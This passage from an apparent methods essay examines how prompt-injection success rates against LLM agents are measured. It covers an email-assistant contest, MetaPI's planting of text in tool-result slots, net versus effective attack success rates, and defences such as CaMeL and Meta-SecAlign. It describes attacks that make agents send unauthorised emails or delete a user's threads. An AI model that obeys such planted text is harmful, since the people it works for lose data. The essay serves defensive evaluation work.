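The contest had four levels. At Level 1, the user asked for a summary of the two most recent emails, and at Level 2, of the ten most recent. The attacker's email was always included at both levels. At Levels 3 and 4, the user asked about a particular subject, such as the budget for the second quarter, and a search returned the ten most relevant emails, so the attack could succeed only if the planted email was among them.

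| Stage reached in the main phase | Submissions | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 371,000 | |
| Entered the context | 362,000 | 98% |
| Not flagged by the defence | 180,000 | 50% |
| Assistant called the email tool | 7,200 | 4% |
| Correct recipient | 6,100 | 85% |
| Correct content | 3,000 | 49% |

The 98% combines all four levels, so it overstates how often the search returned the attacker's email. Every email at Levels 1 and 2 counts as retrieved, so the roughly 9,000 emails that the assistant never received must all come from Levels 3 and 4. If half of the submissions were at those levels, the search returned about 95% of them. If only a tenth were, it returned about 76%.

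Getting an email retrieved was also easier in the retrieval levels than it would be in a real mailbox. The question stayed the same, and the organisers told participants how retrieval worked at each level. After every attempt, participants learned whether the search had returned their email, and they could try again without penalty. Some teams used the subject line to make their email match the question better. The database held only "several" synthetic emails, so the planted one probably competed with few others for the ten places.

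Retrieval doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, judging by how many attempts teams needed before their first success. Against a text classifier, successful teams needed 49 attempts on average at Level 2 and 46 at Level 3. Against a language model acting as a judge, they needed 225 at Level 2 and 518 at Level 3. Level 1 took the most attempts against both defences, even though the planted text was certain to reach the agent's context at that level. These averages are rough, because a few teams needed far more attempts than the rest and many reused at one level what they had learned at another.

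Fewer than 1% of submissions completed every step. Abdelnabi and colleagues take this as a sign that earlier benchmarks miss real-world complexity because they skip most of the steps. In their own contest, however, nearly all attacks failed at the detection or compliance steps, and only about 2% of submissions failed at the search step. The organisers used only Levels 1 and 2 in a second phase with stronger defences.

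The contest also shows that the success rate depends on where exposure is counted, so a report has to specify this. Of all emails that the search returned or the level included, 0.8% succeeded, compared with 1.7% of those that also got past the defence. The contest recorded what the assistant did even with emails that the defence caught. The undetected emails were unusually weak, as the email tool ran for only 4% of them, compared with 19% of the detected ones. A filter therefore lowers exposure and also changes the kind of text that gets through.

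The paper's headline rates are much higher, at 58% for GPT-4o and 22.8% for GPT-5. They measure how often these newer models made unauthorised tool calls when given attacks that participants had already developed against other models. A call counts even if a detector would have caught the email.

### How MetaPI chooses its slots

MetaPI, which Wang and colleagues built around the difference between participants and bystanders, turns existing tests of agents' abilities into injection tests. It first runs an agent on a task with nothing planted. A language model then processes the record of that run, chooses something the agent read to serve as the slot for the planted text, and sets a goal for the attacker. Another model writes the planted text and revises it for up to 12 rounds. Finally, the agent restarts the task from the beginning.

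The choice of slot depends on how the agent uses the information. A necessary write is an action the task requires that changes something outside the agent, such as making a payment. A necessary read supplies information for that action, such as the amount on a bill. Any other read is accidental. A single tool result can contain both necessary and accidental content, so MetaPI also divides each result by owner and labels each part separately.

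In one example, the user asks the agent to delete all the email threads they have read, except starred and priority ones. The agent has to list the threads to find out which to keep, and the list includes a preview of a notification unrelated to the task. MetaPI planted text in that preview. When the agent ran again without a defence, it also deleted two threads that the user wanted to keep.

Wang and colleagues applied this process to AppWorld (which Lia and Dipta also used), VitaBench (customer service) and Terminal-Bench (command-line work). They produced 183 attacks, 94 in necessary content and 89 in accidental content. On AppWorld, the two kinds had similar average ASRs, and which kind scored higher varied between defences.

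The attacks cover 107 of the 150 tasks the team first selected. The team dropped a task if, for example, the agent read nothing an outsider could have written. For Terminal-Bench, a selection program also favoured tasks whose files contained a lot of text that looked like other people's work. The tested tasks are therefore ones in which an agent can encounter planted text, and they are probably more exposed to it than an agent's ordinary workload.

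### Two ways to deliver the text

MetaPI can deliver planted text in two ways. In "proxy" mode, software monitors tool results and adds the planted text to the first one that contains the chosen passage, before the agent sees it. In "env" mode, MetaPI changes the record in the simulated environment, and every later read returns the changed version. All published experiments used proxy mode.

The difference matters when what the agent reads depends on a search. In proxy mode, the app searches the clean records and the planted text is added afterwards, so the text can't raise a record's rank by matching the query or lower it by diluting the original text. In env mode, the planted text could affect the search results, and the agent might see it more than once, for example in a preview and again in the full message. Proxy mode is designed to deliver it only once per run.

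Neither method forces the agent to read the record. On its second run, the agent may take different steps and never receive the chosen passage. MetaPI records the attack as not delivered when this happens, or when adding the text would damage the tool result, for example by breaking its data format.

### Net and effective attack success rates

Wang and colleagues report two rates because some attacks never reach their slot. With N attacks in total, S successes, and U attacks that the logs confirm never reached the slot,

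**net ASR = S / N**

**effective ASR = S / (N − U)**

The two are linked by the share of attacks that reached the slot:

**net ASR = (N − U) / N × effective ASR**

This resembles the product of exposure and compliance, but reaching a slot isn't quite the same as exposure. If a defence deletes the planted text just before the model would have read it, the attack still counts as having reached the slot. Effective ASR can therefore be lower than the ASR over runs in which the text entered the context.

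The table gives the results for 48 attacks on AppWorld.

| Defence | How it works | Reached the slot | Succeeded | Net ASR | Effective ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 41 | 24 | 50.0% | 58.5% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's task around each tool result | 36 | 10 | 20.8% | 27.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks tool results as data | 37 | 12 | 25.0% | 32.4% |
| DataSentinel | Withholds results that disturb a test prompt | 41 | 20 | 41.7% | 48.8% |
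| MELON | Compares the agent's actions with a run that lacks the user's task | 38 | 17 | 35.4% | 44.7% |
| PromptArmor | Deletes text that a model flags | 48 | 17 | 35.4% | 35.4% |
| DRIFT | Checks actions against a plan made in advance | 41 | 11 | 22.9% | 26.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Uses a model trained to resist injections | 4 | 1 | 2.1% | 25.0% |
| CaMeL | Writes a program before reading outside content | 20 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

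Even without a defence, 7 of the 48 attacks never reached their slots, compared with 2 of 85 on VitaBench and 7 of 45 on Terminal-Bench. Terminal-Bench agents typically met the slot 8% of the way through the original run, so an early position didn't guarantee exposure. Command-line agents may miss a slot because they can inspect the same file in many ways, some of which don't print the chosen passage.

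MELON and PromptArmor have the same net ASR, but PromptArmor faced all 48 attacks and MELON only 38. PromptArmor's effective ASR is therefore nine percentage points lower, though with so few attacks that gap could easily be chance.

MetaPI's results show how much guaranteeing that a run reaches the slot can raise a score. While revising the planted text, the system replays the original run up to the slot, so every attempt reaches it. On AppWorld, 37 of 51 attacks (73%) worked at least once at this stage. In fresh runs without a defence, the net ASR was 50% and the effective ASR was 58.5%. Missed slots explain less than half of the fall from 73% to 50%. The rest may be because attacks had to work only once in up to 12 rounds to qualify, and an attack that worked once won't necessarily work again.

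### Defences that change the agent's route

Meta-SecAlign's net ASR of 2.1% is weak evidence of strong protection, because 44 of the 48 attacks never reached their slots. Of the four that did, one succeeded. That 25% rate is also imprecise, since one success in four is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 70%.

On VitaBench, Meta-SecAlign's net attack success rate (ASR), which counts all attacks, was 11.8%, compared with 45.9% for the undefended agent. Most of this apparent protection came from attacks not reaching their slots. Only 28 of 85 did, and ten of those succeeded. The effective ASR, which counts only attacks that reached their slots, was therefore 35.7%, compared with 47.0% for the undefended agent.

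Meta-SecAlign also ran on a small Llama model, while the undefended agent used DeepSeek V4 Flash. With nothing planted, Meta-SecAlign earned only 23% of the available task score on AppWorld, compared with 82.5% for the undefended agent. An agent that makes little progress reads less, as the encounter rates across Lia and Dipta's 16 models also suggest. The experiment didn't test the same Llama model without the training against injections, so it can't show how much that training helped.

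Unlike an ordinary agent, CaMeL uses two models. One writes a program from the user's request without seeing any tool results. The other reads the outside content but doesn't know the user's task. This might well stop an injection from changing that program, but the zero scores in these tests are weak evidence that it does.

On AppWorld, 28 of the 48 attacks never reached their slots, because Wang and colleagues had located those slots by following an ordinary agent. They also found that their software could pass CaMeL the original tool result instead of the altered one, so an attack recorded as delivered may not have reached a model. Even if all 20 remaining attacks had arrived, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

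On Terminal-Bench, no attack reached its slot and CaMeL completed none of the ordinary tasks. Its net ASR was 0%, the same as if the agent had been switched off. Its effective ASR is undefined because calculating it would require dividing by zero.

A defence that keeps an agent away from planted text protects its user, as long as the agent can still do its work. But an attacker who knows about the defence could plant the text somewhere else. The AppWorld slots suited an undefended agent, and the experiment doesn't show how often an attacker would have reached CaMeL with slots chosen for CaMeL's route. Net ASR measures how often attacks succeeded with the original slots, while effective ASR leaves out the attacks that never reached the agent.

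### The case for inserting the text directly

Inserting planted text directly into the context tests whether a model complies with it, separately from whether the model would have retrieved it. If every model receives the same planted text in the same context, a difference in their scores can't come from one model having opened more emails. Developers need this kind of comparison to find out whether extra training made a model more resistant.

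Direct insertion also requires far fewer runs when exposure is rare. If a search returns the planted text for one query in 1,000, a researcher needs about 100,000 full runs to observe 100 exposed ones, but only 100 runs with direct insertion. Exposure also varies between companies' mailboxes, so reporting a separate compliance rate lets each company combine it with an estimate of its own exposure.

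Security tests normally assume a capable attacker. Wang and colleagues assume one who knows the agent, the defence, the model and, in some settings, the user's task. A direct-insertion test also represents some real attackers fairly well, such as a supplier whose invoice the agent must read.

The resulting score covers only cases where the planted text reaches the agent's context, and compliance may differ when the text arrives through a real search. The layout of the context can also affect compliance. In Jia and colleagues' banking tests, moving the tool descriptions after the unchanged planted text lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 48% to 29%.

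A direct-insertion score is often presented as a worst case, on the grounds that a search can only reduce the number of successes. That holds only if the model is no more likely to comply after a real search than when the researcher inserts the text. Suppose a is the ASR with the text inserted, e is the exposure rate in the full system, and c is compliance among exposed runs there. The ASR over all runs is e × c, so it exceeds a whenever

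**e > a / c**

In Chang and colleagues' email tests, GPT-4o-mini ran the attacker's script in 4% of runs with retrieval assumed and in 26% with the full process. At those rates, the 4% direct-insertion score is no longer an upper limit on the overall attack success rate (ASR) once the exposure rate passes about 15% (4/26). At an exposure rate of 1 in 1,000, the direct-insertion score would still be far above the overall ASR, despite the difference in compliance.

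### From a score to a number of attacks

Suppose a company has 50 employees who each ask their assistants 1,000 questions a year, for a total of 50,000. A planted email enters the context for one question in 1,000, and the assistant follows it in 20% of those cases. (All these numbers are invented.) The expected number of successful attacks is

**50,000 × 0.001 × 0.20 = 10**

A direct-insertion benchmark would report an attack success rate (ASR) of 20%. Someone who applied that rate to all 50,000 questions would expect 10,000 successful attacks, which is 1,000 times too many. The overall ASR is only 0.02%, but that still means ten successful attacks a year, a serious problem for the company if each one leaks a confidential file.

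A small end-to-end test could easily miss successful attacks. In 1,000 full runs, the company would expect one exposure and 0.2 successes. If the runs are independent, the company has an 82% chance of seeing no successes. That result would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or 150 successful attacks a year.

The company would learn more from two separate tests. It could first estimate exposure by running many searches without the model, which takes little compute. It could then measure compliance by giving the model the contexts in which planted text appeared. Those contexts would include the part of the planted text that matched the search and the genuine passages returned with it, which would avoid the main weakness of inserting the instructions alone. This works for systems in which a search selects the text. If the agent decides what to open, measuring exposure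 also requires running the model.

### What a report should state

A report should specify who wrote the query that selected the planted text and whether the attacker knew that query. Abdelnabi and colleagues wrote a fixed question for each level. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* used software that overrode the agent's first search. When an agent rewrites the user's question, the report should include both versions, because the attacker may have prepared for the original question and the search may have used the rewritten one.

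Readers also need to know how many passages the system keeps and how many genuine documents on the same subject competed with the planted text. If the researchers added the text after the search had finished, as in MetaPI's proxy mode, they should say that the text did not affect its own rank.

A benchmark report should measure exposure from a log of what entered the model's context and give the number of runs. It should say whether it counts the text before or after a filter, since that choice doubled the conditional rate in the email contest. It should also report scenarios with guaranteed exposure separately from those that rely on a search, because combining them hides how often the search failed to return the text.

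A report should give the attack success rate (ASR) over all runs and over only the runs where the agent was exposed to the injected text, with the counts behind both. For Meta-SecAlign on AppWorld, 1 of 48 attacks succeeded, and only 4 of the 48 reached the injection slot. Readers can see from these counts that the sample is small, which the 2.1% rate alone doesn't show. If no run was exposed, the second rate is undefined and should not be reported as zero.

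These rates depend on how success is defined, so the definition should be reported with them. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Jia and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 48% when any harmful action using the attacker's details counted as success, and 34% when the attacker's whole goal had to be achieved. Tests also need repeated runs, because a model that reasons before acting may comply in one run and refuse in the next. For such models, two runs from the same starting point gave different results in up to 35% of cases. Jia and colleagues estimate that, on three of the four AgentDojo suites, Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode needs 3 to 11 runs per test for the majority result to be right with 90% probability.
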